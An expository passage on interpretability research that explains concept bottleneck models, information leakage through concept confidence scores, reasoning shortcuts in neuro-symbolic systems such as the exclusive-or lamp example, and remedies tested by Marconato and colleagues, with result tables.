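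Arithmetic also suits this approach unusually well, because a program can easily check most properties of a sum. Sovrano and colleagues ran a smaller test on language, in which the model had to judge whether one sentence implies another. The examples target shortcuts that a program can check, such as answering yes whenever the two sentences share their words. The researchers found 29 neurons with rules in Qwen2-7B, 23 of which reached 0.70 on new examples, though the model was right only 61.5 per cent of the time on a balanced set. A program would have much more trouble checking whether a passage is about competition in business. If a language model made that judgment instead, the meaning of the predicate would again depend on how that model interpreted the words.

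## Names fixed before training: concept bottlenecks and reasoning shortcuts

Researchers can choose the names first and train a unit to match each one, instead of guessing what a unit detects after training. The name "bathtub" is much better justified for a unit trained on thousands of photographs marked "bathtub" or "no bathtub" than for a filter that someone named afterwards.

The best-known design of this kind comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), by Koh and colleagues. The first part of the network predicts a list of concepts from the image, and the second part predicts the answer from that list alone. For a knee X-ray, the concepts include bone spurs and the answer is the severity of the arthritis. If the model misses a bone spur, a doctor can correct that value and the second part will recalculate the answer.

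Koh and colleagues found that these models were about as accurate as ordinary networks. They trained them in three ways:

- In independent training, the first part learns to predict the concepts that people recorded, and the second part learns to predict the answer from those same records.
- In sequential training, the first part learns in the same way, but the second part learns from the first part's predictions.
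- In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising the error in the answer plus *λ* times the error in the concepts.

In joint training, *λ* sets the weight given to errors in predicting the named concepts. If *λ* is 0.01, a change that lowers the answer error by 1 reduces the total loss even if it raises the concept error by 99.

### One concept that does the work of ten

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested whether the list of concepts limits the information that reaches the second part. They used 36,369 knee X-rays with ten medical concepts and trained models with only one concept each. For comparison, they predicted the severity from the true value of the same concept. The table gives the root mean square error (lower is better) for two of the concepts and for all ten together.

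| | Concept 1 only | Concept 10 only | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True values | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The true value of concept 10 predicts arthritis severity poorly, but the jointly trained model did almost as well with that concept alone as with all ten. The unit for concept 10 must have carried other information about the arthritis. It could do so because its output can be any number, while a medical concept usually has only a few levels.

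The other two kinds of training gave results much closer to the true values, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that independent training may be the only kind that works as intended. They note that the results of joint training depend on *λ*, so a higher value might have kept the units closer to their names.

Margeloiu and colleagues also looked at a model trained on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing pattern and leg colour. They made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a unit's output. Even after independent training, the maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the legs. The researchers caution that saliency maps may not suit this kind of model.

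The labels could also explain the result. Every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, so a bird whose legs are hidden behind a branch still has a label for leg colour. A unit could learn to recognise the species by its head and output that species' leg colour. On these photographs, the name "leg colour" would have high precision and recall. Recolouring the legs in a photograph would show whether the unit responds to their colour.

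### What a confidence score gives away

Extra information can get into the concept units even when they are trained without class labels. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a model to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The training and test data contained no 4s or 5s, so both concepts were false of every image and the model should have been right half the time. With sequential training, it was right 69 per cent of the time.

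This was possible because the units output probabilities instead of a plain yes or no. Suppose a 9 looks slightly like a 4 and gets 0.02, while a 0 gets 0.001. Both values mean "not a 4", but the second part can use the difference to tell an odd digit from an even one. In the experiment, the output of the "is a 4" unit correlated at −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied. That direction alone predicted odd or even with 86 per cent accuracy.

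Researchers call this leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) illustrates it with a task in which the answer is yes if either of two concepts is true. Leaked information appears as extra structure in a unit's values. The unit for the first concept might output 0.1 when both concepts are false and 0.3 when only the second is true. Both values round to "no", so the unit is perfectly accurate, but the 0.3 reveals that the answer is yes.

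Binarisation would remove that difference, which is an advantage of rule sets. But yes-or-no conditions can also carry more than their names suggest. Mahinpei and colleagues made up concepts by dividing images of digits at random, so that the concepts had no meaning at all, and used them to predict odd or even:

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with yes-or-no values (%) | Accuracy with confidence scores (%) |
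|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8 | 59.2 |
| 10 | 73.3 | 82.7 |
| 100 | 78.3 | 92.4 |

A hundred meaningless conditions were enough to reach 78 per cent accuracy. Accurate predictions from named concepts are therefore weak evidence that those concepts are related to the answer.

### When the list is missing a concept

Joint training is more likely to leak information if the concept list leaves out something the model needs. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with three unrelated facts, each true half the time. The correct answer was yes if at least two were true, but the model had units for only the first two.

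If the first two facts agree, they determine the answer. If they disagree, the answer depends on the third fact, and a model without it has to guess. The best possible accuracy from two facts is therefore 75 per cent. (The paper puts the limit at about 83 per cent, but a network given the true values of the two facts also reached 75.) The jointly trained model was right more than 90 per cent of the time, so the units named after the first two facts must also have carried information about the third.

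The same could happen in a bathroom classifier with labels for bathtubs but none for showers. Joint training could make the "bathtub" unit respond to showers as well, because showers also help identify bathrooms.

Mahinpei and colleagues tried adding a spare, unnamed unit, hoping it would learn the missing fact. It did not do so reliably, and the named units still leaked. They also tried a method that removes correlations between units, but uncorrelated units can still carry information about each other's concepts.

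*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes a stricter design, in which the model must also be able to predict each unit's value from its concept. If the presence of a bathtub determines the value of the "bathtub" unit, the unit can't carry any additional information about showers.

Some work defends leakage, including *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026). Mahinpei and colleagues themselves see a use for it. If confidence scores predict the answer much better than yes-or-no values do, the list of concepts is probably incomplete, and an expert can look for what is missing.

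### Correct rules with wrong concepts

Labelling concepts takes a lot of work, so some systems skip it. They start with rules that people have written and train the units only on the final answers. The units get their names from the rules, in the hope that correct rules will force them to learn the right meanings.

In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) explain why this can fail. They define a reasoning shortcut as a set of wrong concepts that fits the training answers as well as any model can. In their example, a car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. If the "red light" unit also responds to pedestrians, the car still stops whenever it should. But if someone reuses the units in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could mistake a pedestrian for a red light and drive on.

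Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) point out in a later overview, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, that people are likely to trust these names because names in an ordinary logic program mean what the programmer intends. Even a formal proof can mislead. An engineer might prove that the car always stops when `pedestrian` is true, but the proof would not cover a pedestrian the unit failed to detect.

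### Proof by exclusive-or

A model can answer every question correctly while getting every concept wrong. Suppose each photograph shows two lamps, and the correct answer is yes if exactly one of them is on. This is exclusive-or, written *a* ⊕ *b*, where *a* and *b* are 1 for a lamp that is on and 0 for one that is off. A model that has learned both concepts backwards, reporting every lit lamp as off and every unlit lamp as on, still gives the correct answer for every photograph.

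| True *a* | True *b* | Correct answer | Reported *a* | Reported *b* | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The answer depends only on whether the two values differ, and reversing both can't change that:

(1 − *a*) ⊕ (1 − *b*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

The rule is correct, and the table covers every possible combination, so more photographs of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

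Marconato and colleagues give a formula for counting such solutions. It counts the ways of mapping true concepts to reported ones that keep the answer correct for every combination in the training data. In the lamp example, two reported pairs give the correct answer in each of the four rows, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways. Only one of them reports the lamps correctly. If each unit receives input only from its own lamp, only the correct way and the one with both lamps reversed remain.

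*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, meaning ways to change the concepts and still satisfy the rules. In its example, a model has to identify four digits from facts about their sums, and it can swap 1 and 2 without breaking any rules.

### Remedies for reasoning shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues find that the number of shortcuts depends on four things: the rules, the combinations of concepts in the training data, the training objective and the network's architecture. Changing any of these may reduce the number of shortcuts.

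The researchers first tested the architecture on two tasks, exclusive-or with three bits and the addition of two handwritten digits. The training data contained every combination of bits or digits. They used three systems that combine networks with rules differently (DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks), and collected 30 nearly optimal models for each system and task. Every exclusive-or model had learned a shortcut, as had 83 to 100 per cent of the addition models, depending on the system. When the researchers made each concept depend only on its own part of the input, no model learned a shortcut.

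This remedy would not fix the lamp example, where both units can be reversed even if each sees only its own lamp. One way to separate the concepts is to use the same network for every input. A network that reversed every bit would still give the right answer with two bits, but with three it would give the wrong answer, so training would correct it.

Separating the concepts also failed when the training data left out many combinations. In the next test, the models learned addition from only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. The table gives the F1-scores for recognising the digits, out of 100.

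| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Concept labels and entropy | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Without any remedy, Semantic Loss scored 99.3 for the sums and 0.2 for the digits, so its wrong names were almost impossible to detect from its answers. The reconstruction remedy requires the model to redraw the image from its concepts, which discourages it from giving two digits the same name, but it can still swap their names. The entropy remedy encourages the model to use all ten digits equally often. No single remedy worked for all three systems, and Semantic Loss still did poorly with all of them combined.

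Changing the rules worked much better. In another experiment, models that learned only to add scored about zero for recognising the digits, and those that learned only to multiply scored between 38 and 78. Models that learned both scored at least 98. This is because two digits that add up to 5 could be 0 and 5, 1 and 4, or 2 and 3, but if their product is also 6, they must be 2 and 3. Finding a second task that identifies the concepts as clearly is difficult when the images show roads or bathrooms.

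Marconato and colleagues also tested DeepProbLog on real driving scenes with 21 concepts and four actions. It scored 71.4 for the actions but only 39.4 for the concepts. Training it on concept labels as well raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2. The labels didn't help with left turns, because annotators had wrongly marked the relevant concepts as absent in many images and the units learned those mistakes.

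The more recent overview still describes the lack of effective remedies that don't require expensive annotation as an open problem.

### Naming the symbols in tic-tac-toe

The tic-tac-toe experiment in *Logic of Hypotheses* used no concept labels and no names chosen in advance. The network took the handwritten digit in each of the nine cells as input and produced three outputs per cell, which fed into a layer that learned logical rules. The only label was whether X had won, so the system had to learn the symbols and the rules together. Bizzaro and Daniele named the outputs X, O and blank only after training, by checking what each responded to.

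Bizzaro and Daniele used the names to write out the learned rules and test them. Over 30 runs, the best version of their system had an average F1-score of 0.97 on the images, and its written rules scored 0.99. In four runs it learned exactly the right rule, which lists the eight ways for X to get three in a row.

Naming the outputs after training makes a swap harmless. If the second output responds to X, it gets the name X, even if the researchers had planned a different name. Someone who checked the reversed units in the lamp example would likewise name them "lamp off". Naming the outputs afterwards worked for tic-tac-toe because the researchers had built the boards and knew the full list of symbols.

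However, the experiment supports the name X better than the names O and blank. The correct rule mentions only X, so training does little to make the system distinguish O from a blank. An output that responded to both would not hurt performance, but neither name would fit it. Counting how often each output responded to each symbol would test all three names directly.

### The cost of labelling first

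With concept labels, researchers can test every unit's name by measuring its precision and recall on held-out labelled images, whereas NeSyFOLD's filters need a separate test after training. The names also affect what the network learns. If "bathtub" and "giraffe" were swapped in the labels before training, the network would learn different units, whereas swapping them in a finished rule set changes only the words.

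This approach requires someone to write the list of concepts and apply it. A unit trained this way can't easily reveal a concept that has no word yet, which Townsend and colleagues hoped one of their filters would do. Labelling 112 concepts in each of the 11,788 bird photographs would also take about 1.3 million judgments. Labelling them once for each of the 200 species takes only 22,400, but a unit named "leg colour" can then match its labels without using the legs in the photograph.
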